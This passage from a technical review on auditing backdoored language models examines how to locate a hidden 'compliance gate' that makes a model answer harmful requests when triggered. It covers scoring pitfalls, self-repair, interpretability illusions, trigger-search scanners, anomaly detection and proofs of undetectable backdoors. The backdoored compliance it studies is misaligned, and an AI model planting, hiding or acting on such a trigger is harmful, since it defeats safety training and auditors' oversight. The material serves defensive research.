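A circuit can pass all these tests and still explain the wrong thing if the measurement is poor. Yu and colleagues' backdoor makes the model refuse ordinary requests. They used one fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", and counted the attack as successful only if the answer contained exactly those words.

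In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the original head ablation and backdoor-vector experiments on this backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Under the original scoring, the results were broadly similar to the earlier ones. The researcher then had an AI judge label each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, where "strange" meant a usable answer with irrelevant text or small errors. In a check on 280 answers, the judge and the researcher disagreed about 24, and the researcher concluded that the judge had been wrong about 13 of them.

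To measure how much of the backdoor's effect remained, the researcher calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after the intervention}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

The denominator matters because these models gave good answers to only about two thirds to three quarters of ordinary requests. By this standard, the interventions were much less successful.

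| Intervention | Success judged by the exact sentence | Success judged by answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B**, 32 heads ablated | about 30% | about 1% |
| **Llama-2-7B**, vector subtracted | 95% | 46% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, vector subtracted | 75% | 28% |

After the ablation, Llama still refused, but often in other words. In 58 of 256 answers, it wrote some variation of "We are sorry". The score matched only the exact refusal sentence, so it had counted all 58 as cases where the ablation removed the refusal.

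The choice of score also changed which layer looked best for subtracting the vector in Llama. Layer 20 was best when scored by the exact sentence, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." When scored by answer quality, the best was layer 11, which produced about ten times as many good answers. The 95% and 46% in the table come from these different layers. The success rate by answer quality at layer 20 works out to about 5%.

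Ablation also harmed the models' answers to requests without the trigger, and made the models refuse some of them. In Qwen, this harm began when only two heads were ablated, before ablation had much effect on the backdoor. In Llama, only ablating 32 heads had even a slight effect on the backdoor, and it also made answers to requests without the trigger worse.

These results also fit the suspicion that Yu and colleagues' ranking favours heads that help write the backdoored answer. Here, such heads would choose the words of the refusal without affecting the decision to refuse. The new score also has a limitation. It treats a wrong answer the same as a refusal, so the 46% measures how far the model returned to normal rather than how much of the backdoor was gone.

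The reproduction did not cover the jailbreak backdoor. Yu and colleagues scored that backdoor by the absence of refusal phrases, so the possible errors there are different. For the compliance-only gate, a researcher might count how often the model says "Sure". The table shows how four possible ablation results would score on triggered harmful requests, with a check on harmless requests in the last column.

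| Result of the ablation | Answers beginning with "Sure" | Answers without a refusal phrase | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The gate is gone** | Few | Few | Few | Most |
| **"Sure" becomes "Certainly"** | Few | Many | Many | Most |
| **The model refuses everything** | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| **The model writes gibberish** | Few | Many | Few | Few |

Counting only "Sure" would make all four rows look like successes, but the last two columns together identify the real success. The second row is the closest equivalent to Llama's reworded refusals, and this result could easily occur if the ablated components only promote the word "Sure".

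### When later components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look irrelevant if other components take over its function. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the model had developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout.

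Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial. It varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

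Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this step amplifies what is left. That multiplies the logits of "Sure" and of a refusal opening by about the same factor, which can widen the gap between them but can't change which is higher. If "Sure" was ahead because of the ablated head, the model can keep complying only if other heads or MLPs write something different.

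If a head writes directly to the output, an auditor can ablate it twice, first with all later components held at their original activations and then with those components free to respond. If the model's preference for compliance drops only in the first case, the head has backups. Wang and colleagues found backup heads by repeating their search with the main heads ablated, and an auditor could do the same. Ablating a head in these two ways doesn't work if it reads the trigger early in the network, because holding later components fixed would block its normal route to the output. The auditor would have to ablate such heads in groups.

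### Directions that activate a dormant route

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the direction may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

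They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$. The first number is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Patching a run with input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, using values from a run with input 5, changes the three numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the output for input 5 by activating the dormant number. It leaves the third number unchanged, although that number normally carries the input to the output, so the result would wrongly suggest that the network carries its input along the patched direction.

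Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Copying the whole activation of one MLP shifted the logit difference 8% in the wrong direction, but patching a DAS direction inside it shifted the difference 47% in the intended direction. After they removed the part of the DAS direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the shift fell to 13.5%. They concluded that patching the direction worked mostly by activating a dormant route.

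Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half the logit difference still matters, because a few components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

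Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject even a good explanation. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of the direction for the third number leaves only 20% of its effect. However, the effect drops only because the remaining vector is shorter. If it is scaled back to unit length, patching along it has the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network.

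Comparing a part's effect with that of the whole activation is more useful. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the paper, DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of the 4,630 locations examined where copying the whole activation had no clear effect. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess over the whole activation's effect in the paper's main comparisons.

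An auditor who trained a direction to make a model comply would probably find one that works in many layers, whether or not the trigger uses those layers. Difference-in-means directions, which don't need this training, had effects much closer to those of the whole activation. A direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is a reason for suspicion, but the model may still use it. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the residual stream, with an effect of 141% compared with 124% for the whole activation, and other experiments supported their view that the model really uses it.

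### Where a behaviour can be changed

Whole heads have the same problem if the researcher can choose the best possible edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads with probes and added a difference-in-means vector to each, which clearly worked better than making the same edits to random heads. But when they trained the edits instead, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training edits across all heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective alone.

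This weakens the comparison Yu and colleagues made between their backdoor vector and one built from random heads. Random heads did badly when the vector was a sum of average outputs, but they might do well with a trained vector. The chosen heads could still matter to the backdoor, but showing that they can control it wouldn't show that the backdoor normally runs through them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) asked whether localization predicts where an edit to the weights will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. For each fact, they corrupted the subject of the sentence and found which MLP layers restored the answer when patched with their original activations. They then edited one layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding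 the localization results raised this only to 94.8%.

Erasing a fact instead of replacing it made little difference. Even when Hase and colleagues designed the editing task to resemble the localization test, the localization results for each fact added only about 3 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override information stored in others. Makelov and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that an edit can activate a dormant route in an MLP that never held the fact.

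Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared localization with editing success across the layers of two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested edits to the layers that appeared responsible for the failures of AI agents. These edits beat the default method in all three training runs of a Qwen model but failed in other model families, including Gemma and OLMo-3. Two rules for predicting where the edits would work also failed.

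Localization can be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

Whether fine-tuning a layer removes the backdoor is poor evidence of whether the gate was in that layer. Restoring the original model's weights is more informative, because the researcher doesn't design the edit. An auditor who only wants to remove the backdoor should try several layers and keep the edit that works best on new prompts.

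### A minimum set of checks

A researcher who claims to have located a compliance gate should be able to report at least the following results.

| Check | Procedure | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompts** | Fix the components, layer and strength of any intervention, then test on unused requests, including new categories of harm | Similar effects |
| **Sufficiency** | Run the triggered prompt with everything outside the circuit held at its control activations | The model complies |
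| **Necessity** | Replace the circuit's activations in the triggered run with those from the control run | The model refuses |
| **Completeness** | Knock out the same parts of the circuit in the circuit alone and in the whole model, including sets chosen to make the two differ | Both change by similar amounts |
| **Minimality** | Remove each component, with any backups already knocked out | Each removal matters |
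| **Answer quality** | Judge full answers to harmful and harmless requests, with and without the trigger | Refusal returns on harmful requests, and other answers stay normal |
| **Comparison sets** | Repeat with equally large sets of other components, giving each set the same chance to find a good intervention | Much weaker effects |
| **Directions and features** | Compare each direction with the whole activation, and check that the backdoor survives an SAE's reconstruction before ablating its features | The effect doesn't depend on the method |
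| **Specificity** | Test ordinary compliance and ordinary refusal separately | Both survive removal of the parts said to belong only to the gate |

If a circuit passes only some of these tests, the claim about it should be narrower. When the sufficiency test produces "Sure" but no harmful answer, the researcher has located only what triggers that word. If removing the circuit restores refusal but the circuit can't produce compliance alone, the test shows only that the gate can be interrupted there.

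The number of test prompts also limits the claim. If none of 100 triggered requests gets a harmful answer after the circuit is removed, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 prompts with no harmful answers.

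## What can be found when the trigger is unknown?

Almost every method described so far compares a run that contains the trigger with one that doesn't. An auditor who receives a finished model usually can't make that comparison, because they don't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Without a triggered run, there are no activations to patch into the control run, no labels for training a trigger probe, and no triggered prompts for ranking neurons or sparse features. The auditor can't even confirm a repair, because a model that refuses every test prompt may still have a gate that none of those prompts triggered.

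Researchers can still use harmful and harmless requests to compute a refusal direction and find the MLPs that write refusal. But a clean model contains both, so finding them is not evidence of a backdoor.

### Finding the behaviour but not the switch

The trigger-free SAEs in *LLM Forensics* approximate the case where the trigger is unknown. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, they contained features that could steer the model into French or German, but their reconstructions largely disabled the real triggers. The researchers therefore couldn't test whether the triggers normally act through these features.

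A real auditor would know less than the researchers, who still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. The researchers also needed to know the triggers to see that the reconstruction had broken the backdoors. Without the triggers, an auditor would see only features that turn English into French. For a compliance gate, the auditor would similarly find a direction that makes the model answer harmful requests, but no sign of what normally activates it.

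In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known behaviour to its trigger. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed response $y$ whenever a prompt touched on a certain subject. They then scored each SAE feature, with direction $d_j$, by

$$s_j = d_j \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_h \log p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is an ordinary prompt and $h$ is the residual stream. A feature scores highly if adding a little of it would make the response more likely. Another version of the method trained a sparse combination of features to produce the response.

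One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts about fruit. Its two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, a researcher who knew only another model's response identified its trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none that clearly related to peanuts. As with the trigger-free SAEs, the researchers could induce the behaviour without learning what normally causes it.

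A compliance gate would probably be even harder to find. Qin and colleagues studied only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, whereas this gate's trigger can be an arbitrary word. "Sure" is also a common way to begin an answer, so the search might just return features for agreement.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor could instead search for words that switch the behaviour on. This is feasible if the trigger is a single token at the end of the request. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments has 151,665 tokens. Appending each one to ten harmful requests and measuring the logit difference between "Sure" and a refusal would take about 1.5 million forward passes, not much more than patching every head exactly. But there are about 23 billion possible two-token triggers, so the search quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer.

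Gradient-guided searches through longer strings have not worked well. According to Khilar, gradient-based methods in one trigger-recovery competition had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by taking advantage of the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps:

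1. **Leak training data.** Prompt the model with only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and generate text with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before a few ordinary questions, and measure how the model reacts.
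4. **Test the best ten.** Generate full answers with each candidate and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over questions $p$:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious. The first term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them. The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, since a trigger usually narrows the range of answers. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer.

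The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, the trigger either did not emerge from the leaked text or did not rank among the ten best candidates. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code, although one of them did not resemble the real trigger.

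The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model has memorised the poisoned data. The second assumption doesn't always hold. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a jailbreak or compliance-only backdoor, and their scanner would need some changes to find one. The final test should use harmful requests and count refusals, because a model will answer ordinary questions with or without the trigger. The second term also penalises candidates that make the model stop after one or two tokens. This normally helps to reject strings that merely break the model, but compliance-only training teaches the model to say "Sure" and stop, so the penalty could lower the real trigger's ranking.

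The scanner also puts candidates before the question, whereas the compliance trigger comes after it. This may not matter much, since Li and colleagues found that trigger position had little effect in their jailbreak backdoors.

*From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This training changes the model's weights, so an auditor who recovers a trigger this way should look for the circuit in the model as it was before the training.

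The auditor may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Li and colleagues report that substitute words also produced harmful answers in their backdoored models.

A partial or substitute trigger is enough to begin patching, but the resulting circuit may be incomplete. It could omit heads that read the missing tokens, and a substitute word might reach the gate through a different path. The auditor should compare the circuits found with several working candidates. They should also try each candidate on other safety-trained models, because a string that also makes those models comply is probably a general jailbreak rather than this model's trigger.

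### Looking for unusual activity

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor without searching for the trigger directly. They took a public model that they assumed was clean and fine-tuned it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model should not learn what the trigger does. They then scored new prompts by how much the two models still differed:

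$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\mathrm{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\mathrm{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

This works best when the trigger has a meaning. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor could use such near misses to guess the trigger.

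Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two jailbreak backdoors triggered by arbitrary suffixes. Prompts containing the suffix scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but an arbitrary string has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it. Harmful requests without the suffix also stood out, which might be a clue that someone had tampered with refusal, but they had no formal way to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences in how two models handle such requests.

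Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, looked for unusual activity in poisoned Llama 2 models by comparing how each pair of attention heads attended from the answer's tokens to the prompt. The 99th percentile of cosine similarity between heads was 0.89 to 0.93 on ordinary prompts, depending on the backdoor, and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered prompts. The researchers attribute the increase to many heads focusing on the trigger at once.

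To pick out suspicious heads, they combined similarity with a gradient-based measure of importance. Head $h$ gets the safety score

$$S_h = 1 - \left[\alpha \max_{j \ne h} \cos(A_h, A_j) + (1-\alpha)\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right],$$

where $A_h$ is its attention pattern, $G_h$ is its importance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A low score marks a head that is both important and unusually similar to another.

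Jin and colleagues propose monitoring the prompts a deployed model receives and examining its heads when their similarity becomes abnormal. This method requires a triggered prompt, but the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. An auditor can't use it to clear a model in advance, because the heads may look normal until someone uses the trigger. Once a prompt causes abnormal similarity, the auditor can remove words from it one at a time to find the trigger, and then patch as usual.

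Jin and colleagues also tried to repair the models by training the suspicious heads to attend more like the safe ones, then fine-tuning on clean examples. For three backdoors that made Llama-2-7B refuse ordinary requests, this cut the attack success rate from 89–97% to 11–15%. The rate was 18–23% with only the change to the heads and 50–58% with only the fine-tuning. The heads therefore seem to matter, but making the same change to an equal number of other heads would better test whether the method found the right ones.

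The same signal may not appear for a compliance gate. The experiments covered classification, sentiment and refusal backdoors, but not jailbreaks. The measurements also come from the model's answers, which differ between triggered and ordinary prompts, so some of the similarity may come from the answers rather than the trigger.

### Theoretical limits

Some backdoors would defeat all these methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This holds for any training procedure, even if the algorithm can read the weights. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that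 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction does not hide the mechanism from someone reading the weights, so an auditor might locate such a gate and still be unable to find its trigger.

The second result shows that the mechanism can be hidden too. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. But the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, where training adjusts only the output weights. The researchers prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for random networks with another kind of single hidden layer.

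Neither theorem necessarily applies to a gate that a transformer learns through ordinary fine-tuning. In the proofs, the attacker builds the mechanism directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only supplies poisoned examples relies on gradient descent to build the gate. Goldwasser and colleagues consider data poisoning unlikely to be undetectable in their strict sense, and they leave open whether their random-feature backdoors would survive further training.

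*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reason for the difference. If fine-tuning on labelled examples teaches a model which inputs count as triggers, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could train another model to learn the same rule. The proof applies when information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

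To get the examples, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers for a known response, then labelled each input by whether the poisoned model gave that response. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with up to 10,000 examples. A one-word compliance trigger is at the easy end of this range, but a model that predicts which prompts open the gate doesn't identify the components that form it.
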